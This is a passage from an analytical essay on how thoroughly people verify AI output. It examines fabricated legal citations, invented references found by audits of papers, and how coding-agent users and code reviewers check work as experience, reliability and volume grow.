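The United States has about six and a half times as many recorded cases as Canada but about eight times as many people, so Canada has slightly more recorded cases per person. This doesn't show that Canadians check less, because the database relies on public contributions, and the chance that someone notices and submits a case may differ by country.

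The database also covers false quotations, plagiarised arguments and outdated legal advice, and it combines lawyers with people who represent themselves in court. The people in it most often used general chatbots, particularly ChatGPT. The data suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable, though they can hallucinate too. But without knowing how many people use each tool, we can't tell how much of the difference in case numbers comes from reliability and how much from popularity.

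People who represent themselves have the same duty not to cite false cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Former Fox Anchor Andrea Tantaros's Court Filings Contained Inaccurate Citations* (2026) quotes a court order about one such person. After an opposing lawyer pointed out errors in her brief, she withdrew some of the citations, then filed another paper that also contained inaccurate citations. The judge inferred that she had used AI without verifying the citations and warned her that she could face sanctions if she did it again.

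The case is her own, so a person in her position has more at stake personally than a lawyer and may have a stronger motive to check. But she probably knows less about how to look up a case or judge whether it supports her argument. A total that includes both groups therefore can't show how often professional training fails.

Charlotin's data show an eightfold increase in court filings with hallucinations over a year, compared with the twelve months before. That doesn't mean lawyers had become eight times as careless. The number of recorded cases is roughly

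N × s × r,

where N is the number of AI-assisted filings, s is the share of them that still contain an AI error when someone files them, and r is the share of those errors that someone notices and adds to the database. If four times as many people used AI for their filings and the share of errors recorded doubled, the total would rise eightfold with no change in s. If AI use rose eightfold and the share recorded doubled, the same total would mean that s had halved.

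Both other numbers have probably grown. More lawyers use AI than in 2023, and opponents and judges now know what an invented case looks like. National Law Review suggests that opponents may also have a financial incentive to look for false citations, because Failla made Feldman pay for MacMull's work. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to point out such citations in their opponents' filings.

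Even s doesn't measure the check rate. It equals p × (1 − v × d), so it can fall because people check more (higher v), people recognise more errors (higher d), or AI systems invent fewer cases (lower p). Nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that lawyers checked and corrected, so the 1,116 American examples could come from 100,000 AI-assisted filings or from a million. About one in 90 filings would have led to a recorded hallucination in the first case, and about one in 900 in the second.

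An opponent can show in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but may need an hour to show that a real case doesn't support a claim. In the Illinois case, the other side first reported one false case and later found problems with fourteen citations. Court records therefore probably miss many of the errors that take careful reading to find. Gorenstein's count also leaves out real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case wasn't where the lawyer said it was and had nothing to do with the point she cited it for.

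A random audit would provide better evidence. Researchers could draw 1,000 briefs from each year's filings and look up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained about the brief. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case, the researchers would find about ten such briefs a year. They would also need to ask the lawyers which briefs were written with AI and what they had checked before filing.

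## Invented references in papers and official reports

Several groups have taken all the papers from a conference or archive and searched for the works in their reference lists, whether or not a reader had complained. Because we know how many papers they checked, we can use these audits to estimate how common invented references are. Court records lack such a total, and nobody has looked up every citation in a random sample of legal briefs.

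As with invented court cases, anyone who tries to look up an invented reference will normally find that it doesn't exist. If one is published, probably nobody tried to look it up.

### How the audits work

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 by eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software extracted 2.2 million references, searched for each title in academic databases and then on the web, and flagged 2,530 that had no close match. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month looking for these by hand. They found that 1,301 were real publications and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The other 739 were invalid. Nobody could trace 603 of them, and 136 had serious errors, such as a wrong title. The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total.

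To see what the software had missed, the team also checked 400 references that it had accepted. All were valid, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.7%, or about 16,000 of the 2.2 million references.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, studied 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences and their workshops. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but when they checked the flagged references by hand, they could confirm an invented reference in only 295 of those papers. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers flagged rose from 14% to 18%, while the confirmed share rose from 0.28% to 2.59%. Relying on the flags alone would have greatly overstated how many papers had invented references and understated how fast the share was growing.

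*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, also found that most of the suspicious references were real. The 30 invented ones appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026.

The largest audit of medical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, covered 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that Topaz's team compared each reference with the official record for its identifier. The team counted a reference as fabricated if it didn't match the record and its title wasn't in any of four databases. About 91% of the flagged references were correctly identified as fabricated.

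| Audit | Papers | Share with an invented or invalid reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 0.76% to 0.98% a year in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three computational linguistics conferences | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Topaz's team, reported by CIDRAP | PubMed Central, open access | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |

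### Why the rates differ

The rates depend heavily on what the auditors count. Several groups have scanned the 2025 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, listed 100 invented references in 51 of 4,841 papers, or about 1% (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). An employee checked every flagged reference by hand, according to Fortune (2026). But *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two references that are probably invented.

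Their definition includes real titles with substantially wrong authors, and they used an automated web search to recheck doubtful cases. GPTZero also counted some references with real titles and invented authors, so the definition may explain only part of the gap. GPTZero says it found hundreds of invented references but lists only 100, so its 1% is a minimum. The company benefits from publicity about the problem, though its published figure is the lower one.

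Estimates for PubMed Central differ even more. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references from four archives, including a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers. They estimate that 0.27% of the references in PubMed Central papers were invented as of August 2025. The papers in their sample have just over 50 references each, so that is about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found about 51 per 10,000 at the end of 2025, some 27 times fewer.

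Topaz's figure is probably too low. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the audit verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, and an invented reference may have neither. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high, because it depends on an assumption about how many references would have been untraceable without AI.

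### References before chatbots

Authors miscopied references long before ChatGPT. One paper at a 2022 security conference cited a study from another conference's proceedings, but Xu and colleagues searched those proceedings and didn't find it. They also found 16 papers that cited a real work under the same wrong title, apparently because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests that people rarely make up references themselves. That may be true of deliberate invention, but references that nobody can trace are not so rare. Some of these may point to internal reports that outsiders can't see.

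Invented references can also reach authors through sources they have good reason to trust. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, and more than one published paper cites it. An author who searched for the title there would have found an entry and might have stopped looking. So an invented reference suggests that the author citing it never opened the work, but it doesn't prove that the author used AI or didn't check at all.

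An audit therefore needs a baseline from before chatbots, and Zhao and colleagues built their method around one. They matched titles against two large databases, removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. The share of references they couldn't trace had been fairly stable until late 2022, and they measured how far it rose above that level afterward. They didn't try to decide whether each untraceable reference was invented.

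By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, an archive of papers that are often not yet peer reviewed; 0.21% on bioRxiv, a similar archive for biology; and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

This method avoids attributing old kinds of error to AI only if those errors would have stayed equally common. If authors have also begun to cite more obscure documents that the databases don't cover, some of the excess consists of real references. But the excess was larger in fields where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing, which supports the view that AI caused much of it.

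### From affected papers to unchecked references

The audit by Xu and colleagues is the best for estimating what these rates imply about checking, because people confirmed the invalid references by hand and the data begin nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. In 2025, 1.61% of 14,607 papers, or about 235, contained an invalid reference. At the 2020 to 2024 average rate of 0.89%, about 130 would have. The excess is about 105 papers, or 0.72% of the 2025 total. Ignoring the baseline would more than double this estimate.

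Suppose that AI caused the whole excess, and that researchers asked an AI system for references for 30% of the papers. Then 2.4% of those papers were published with an invented reference from the AI. This 2.4% equals p × (1 − v × d), where p is the share of those papers for which the AI suggested at least one invented reference. Because p is unknown, we can't infer from the 2.4% what share of AI users failed to check.

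The table shows what the same 2.4% would mean if each author took five suggestions from the AI and errors among them were independent.

| Share of AI suggestions that are invented | Papers with at least one before checking (p) | Share of those papers corrected before publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 53% | 95% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 51% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 3% |

The first row uses the error rate of the best of 13 AI models that Xu and colleagues tested, all released by September 2025. They asked the models for lists of references, which isn't how most authors use them. The other two rates are hypothetical, but a tool that searches a database before it answers could plausibly reach them. So the audit is compatible with authors catching nearly every invented reference or almost none.

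When authors don't check AI-suggested references, their papers usually show no sign of it. If 1% of suggested references are invented, an author who uses five unchecked has a 95% chance of citing only real papers. The last column also includes corrections by co-authors and reviewers, so the person who asked the AI may have caught fewer errors than it shows.

### What researchers say they check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, and 94 gave usable answers. Of the 75 who use AI tools for research, 65 said they always verify an AI-supplied reference outside the tool, even if it looks perfect. Thirteen admitted citing a paper an AI suggested without reading the full text. These answers are compatible, because a title search takes seconds and shows only that the paper exists.

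People were less strict about checking whether a paper supports their claim. Of the 84 who answered, 57% said they verify this every time, and 45% said they would cite a paper based on its abstract or title if they couldn't get the full text. Among all 94, 41.5% had copied a ready-formatted reference from the internet without checking its content. This doesn't necessarily mean they hadn't read the paper, since a person can read a paper carefully and then copy its details from a website.

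Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated how careful they are. The survey is also small, and some respondents came through social media, so it can't establish how common these habits are.

A few respondents said they ask an AI whether a paper exists, but the models that Xu and colleagues tested were poor at this. Given 50 valid and 50 invalid references, the models classified an average of 38% correctly, worse than guessing. The researchers turned on web search but couldn't be sure that it worked fully for every model, and newer models may do better.

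Some published references look as though nobody read them. GPTZero's list includes works by "John Doe and Jane Smith" and by "Firstname Lastname", and archive numbers that end in a row of Xs. A person may have typed some of these placeholders, but any author who read the reference list before submitting should have noticed them. Such cases are unusual. CIDRAP reports that the invented references in medical papers generally had the right format, a suitable topic and the names of real researchers.

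Less experienced authors seem more likely to publish invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that when an arXiv paper contained such references, its last-named author had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references. Experienced researchers may recognise a false title because they know the literature, and a larger team has more people who might open a source. But newer researchers may instead ask AI for references more often, so they could publish more invented ones even if they check just as carefully.

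Not every invented reference is a failure to check. Topaz's team found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Someone faking a paper may not care whether its references exist.

### Reviewers and editors

Several people besides the authors usually handle a paper before it is published, but they remove few invented references. Each of the NeurIPS papers on GPTZero's list had at least three reviewers. Zhao and colleagues matched 2,241 bioRxiv papers containing untraceable references to their later journal versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Some of the rest may have disappeared without anyone noticing they were invented, for example when an author cut a paragraph.

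Moderators at arXiv screen papers before they appear. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 papers that the moderators had rejected and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these papers for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through moderation.

Reviewers often don't check references carefully. Of the 30 reviewers surveyed by Xu and colleagues, seven said they do and 18 said they skim them. Twenty-four had never suspected that a submission contained a fake reference. Reviewers also have more papers to review. Submissions to the main research track of NeurIPS rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025, according to Fortune.

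More than 90% of the researchers surveyed said that authors are primarily responsible for the accuracy of references. That is reasonable if authors do check, but an author who expects reviewers to catch mistakes may be less careful, as the partners in the Chicago lead-poisoning case seem to have been. Topaz told ThePrint that "most people assume someone is checking" and that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

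Software could do part of the checking cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. A person would still need to review the flagged references, since many of them are real. Scanning also doesn't easily show whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider such misused citations more common than invented ones, and harder to detect.

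### Official reports

Official reports can contain invented references too. Zhao and colleagues cite an article in the journal *Science* about fake citations in a high-profile American report on children's health. Trump administration officials played down the fake citations. Like a court order, the report is only one case, so it can't show how often checking fails.

It can also be harder to tell who should have checked the references. A government department may commission a report from a consultant, and an official who has never seen the sources may approve it. The person who asked an AI system for a reference may not work for the organisation that publishes the report.

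Zhao and colleagues expect invented content to be more common in government reports than in science, because science has better databases and stronger norms about citation. They didn't measure this. It is plausible, but a government department may have lawyers and specialists who read a report more closely than a conference reviewer reads a paper.

Researchers could test the claim with the methods they already use on papers, because governments publish many of their reports and the academic works cited in them are in the same databases. An audit could look up the academic references in every report that a department published from 2018 onwards and compare the rates of invented references before and after chatbots became common.

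## How checking changes with experience, reliability and volume

After a year of using a coding agent, a developer has more practice with it, the model behind it has probably become more reliable, and she may give it much more work. Each of these could affect how much she checks, and their effects are easy to confuse because the changes usually happen together. Checking less may be a sensible way to save time if the agent is making fewer errors, but if she does it because she has ten times as much to read, she may be acting on more errors than before.

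### Experience with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different numbers of past sessions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

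People may be reviewing less as they come to trust the agent, but Anthropic thinks they are supervising it differently. In its account, new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder gave the interruptions less weight in its report on the study, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

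The two rates are consistent with either interpretation. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and they may have watched those turns closely or not at all. Users may also have interrupted because they changed their minds about what they wanted, rather than because they caught an error.

The rise in interruptions could also come from longer turns, which give people more to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when they seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users of the tool differed by the same amount, interruptions would have fallen from one per 100 actions to one per 133. This only illustrates how interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action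 fall, because expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with a tool.

A permission prompt comes before the action, whereas someone who is watching may see a command only after it has started. That matters less if the person can undo the damage, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. In Anthropic's planted-error test, people stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. If that rate holds in real work, someone who turns off the prompts and watches instead would do as well by noticing about one dangerous command in seven in time to stop it.

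The default setting also weakens the comparison between new and experienced users. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed its settings, so some of the rise may come from people discovering that they could turn the prompts off. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans. New users on those plans who never open the settings see few prompts, so later figures won't be comparable with these.

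The second is self-selection. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February 2026, a user had to average almost five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have wanted the agent to have more autonomy from the start. Users who disliked supervising it may have left before they reached 50 sessions.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and plant harmless versions of dangerous actions in their auto-approved sessions. If people learn to supervise by watching the agent, they should stop a larger share of these actions, and sooner, after 500 sessions than after 20. If they just stop looking, the share should stay the same or fall. Records of whether the agent's window was open on the screen would also help.

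Knowing the subject may matter more than knowing the tool. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, experts reached a verified success in 15% of the sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, while novices did so in 4%. But a language model rated each user's expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify and by whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse. People who checked carefully were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so the gap is not clear evidence that expertise itself leads people to catch more mistakes.

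Experts also have more output to check. Each of their prompts produced about 3,200 words, compared with 600 for novices. At 250 words a minute, an expert would need about 13 minutes to read all the output from one prompt, and a novice would need less than two and a half.

### More reliable systems

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, isolates the effect of reliability by changing the quality of the AI and keeping everything else the same. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge the applicants' mathematical ability. He randomly gave the recruiters good AI recommendations, worse ones or none. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and followed the recommendations more readily. Recruiters with the worse AI worked harder, overruled it more and learned to use it better.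 They also judged the applicants more accurately than the group with the better AI did.

In Lijo's model, a person with a better AI can check less and still act on the same share of errors, so the fall in effort alone would not be surprising. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse than that, perhaps because they trusted the better AI too much or cared more about finishing quickly than about being accurate.

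A better AI can't always have this effect, though. Suppose a new system makes half as many errors as the old one. Even if the user stops checking completely, she acts on half as many errors as the old system made. She is worse off only if she used to catch more than half of them. In general, the new system can leave more errors than the old one only if

old catch rate > proportional fall in the error rate.

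In the planted-error tests of coding agents and the simulated assistant, people caught about 14% to 60% of errors. Someone who catches errors at a rate in that range could easily end up worse off if she switches to a tool that makes 10% fewer errors and stops checking because of the improvement, but not if the tool makes 90% fewer. This assumes that she uses the new tool for the same amount of work and that its remaining errors do no more harm than the old tool's errors did.

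Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the employees went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3. They may have intervened less because less went wrong. Whether that explains the whole drop depends on the success rates, which Anthropic doesn't give. If success rose from 28% to 56%, failures fell by 39%, about as much as interventions did. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only 11%, so employees intervened almost a third less often per failure. This calculation is rough, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks and the interventions cover all sessions. The employees also had four more months of practice by December, so the figures can't separate the effect of reliability from that of experience.

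### More output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month before the target and 44.3 by the end, 2.09 times as many. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level.

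The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviews made up for much of this decline, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The next table converts these shares into numbers, starting from 100 pull requests before the target. The results are approximate because the study's baselines don't all cover exactly the same months.

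| Review by a human | Before the target | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at this company commented on more pull requests than before, but their reviewing grew much more slowly than the code did, as one would expect if reviewers have limited time. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but a reviewer with twice the load has less time to read carefully.

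Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. They were no less likely to get a human review. They may have spent some of the extra time waiting in a queue.

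The study doesn't show how closely developers read the code they had requested, but they had more to read too. The average developer's changes grew from about 5,200 lines a month to about 12,500, while her active days rose only from 14.1 to 15.2. To read every line before passing it on, she would have had to read about 820 lines per active day, up from 370. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, so she could no longer rely on having read the code as she typed it.

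Long tasks create a similar problem even for people who make few requests. On its programming interface, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. We would expect the opposite pattern if people checked most where errors were most likely. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

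### What a flat revert rate can show

The company's quality figures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This may not mean that the remaining checks were good enough.

However, a revert requires somebody to notice the problem and decide to undo the change. The share of changes that end up reverted is roughly

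p × (1 − v × d) × q,

where v × d is the catch rate of everyone who checks before the merge, and q is the share of missed errors that somebody later reverts. Suppose 10% of changes contain a defect, checks catch half of those, and developers later revert 40% of the rest. They revert 2% of all changes. If checks then catch only a fifth of the defects and developers revert only a quarter of the rest, they still revert 2%, but the share of defective changes that get merged has risen from 5% to 8%. Both numbers could plausibly fall together, because people who haven't read the code are less likely to notice a fault in it later.

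With three times as many pull requests, a constant revert rate means three times as many reverted changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* treats its results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It also says that its measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, so the researchers checked whether developers opened a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written pull request. They did so more often than after other pull requests, but they also opened more new features, so they may have been busier. The researchers had no data on which files each change touched, so they couldn't tell whether a fix was related to the earlier change.

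Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, used 2025 data from popular open-source projects. They looked for fixes to the same files within 30 days of a pull request being merged, then used human annotators and a language model to judge whether each fix repaired that pull request's changes. About 3.7% of merged pull requests from agents needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of those from humans. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

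This suggests that a revert rate can miss a real difference, though the agents and projects differed from the company's. The same agent opened about 70% of the fixes to agents' pull requests. If a developer can ask an agent to repair its own bug in a few minutes, she has little reason to revert the change. The higher odds don't show that people checked agents' code less carefully, because the agents may have made more errors to begin with.

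### Who merges an agent's work

In open-source projects, the person who launches an agent can often merge its work without anyone else looking at it. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the account that submitted the pull request also merged it for 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. The agent figure may understate how often people merge work they requested, because some agents submit code from their own accounts, which makes the user who merges it look like a separate person.

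Before a developer merges her own agent's code, she may have read all of it, or a colleague may have approved it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents and found that 61% had none. Most of the rest had only AI reviewers. Their counts imply that a human took part in a recorded review of about 16% of all the pull requests.

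In projects that had both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the humans' went unreviewed. By the same calculation, humans reviewed about 30% of the agents' work and 31% of other people's. Much of the 61% therefore seems to come from projects where review is rare. Some of these may have a single maintainer working with an agent. She would be the only possible human reviewer, and GitHub may have no record of what she read.

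In the shared projects, about 26% of human reviewers' comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues interpret this as reviewers steering the agent instead of independently evaluating its code. But a reviewer may need to read the code before she knows what to tell the agent, so an instruction can result from a check. Duma and colleagues' category for ordinary review comments also includes "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which a reviewer can write without checking the code.

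Other evidence suggests that reviewers put more work into AI code when they do review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. Yet they reported a similar range of checks for both, so lower trust may not change how people check.

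The practitioners also said they give weight to the expertise of the person who prompted the AI when they judge an AI-written pull request. That is sensible if she has read the code, but if she expects the reviewer to read it, they could both approve code that neither has checked properly, as the Chicago lawyers did with their brief.

### Losing the ability to check

A person may also become worse at recognising errors, which lowers the detection rate, d, even if she checks as often as before. In a month-long study from 2026, the MIT Media Lab found that people who used AI to verify news became worse at spotting falsehoods without it.

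The result is about unaided judgment, so people might still do well while the AI is available and right. But someone checking an AI's output often needs to judge it without another AI's help, particularly when both systems would make the same mistake. The study was also about news, and a programmer or lawyer who still does some of the work by hand may not lose her skills in the same way.

If people lose the ability to check, they also have less reason to try. If a person's detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, the break-even error rate in the earlier five-minute example doubles from 5.2% to 10.4%. She would be right to stop checking a system that is wrong 8% of the time, and would lose the practice that might have restored her skill.
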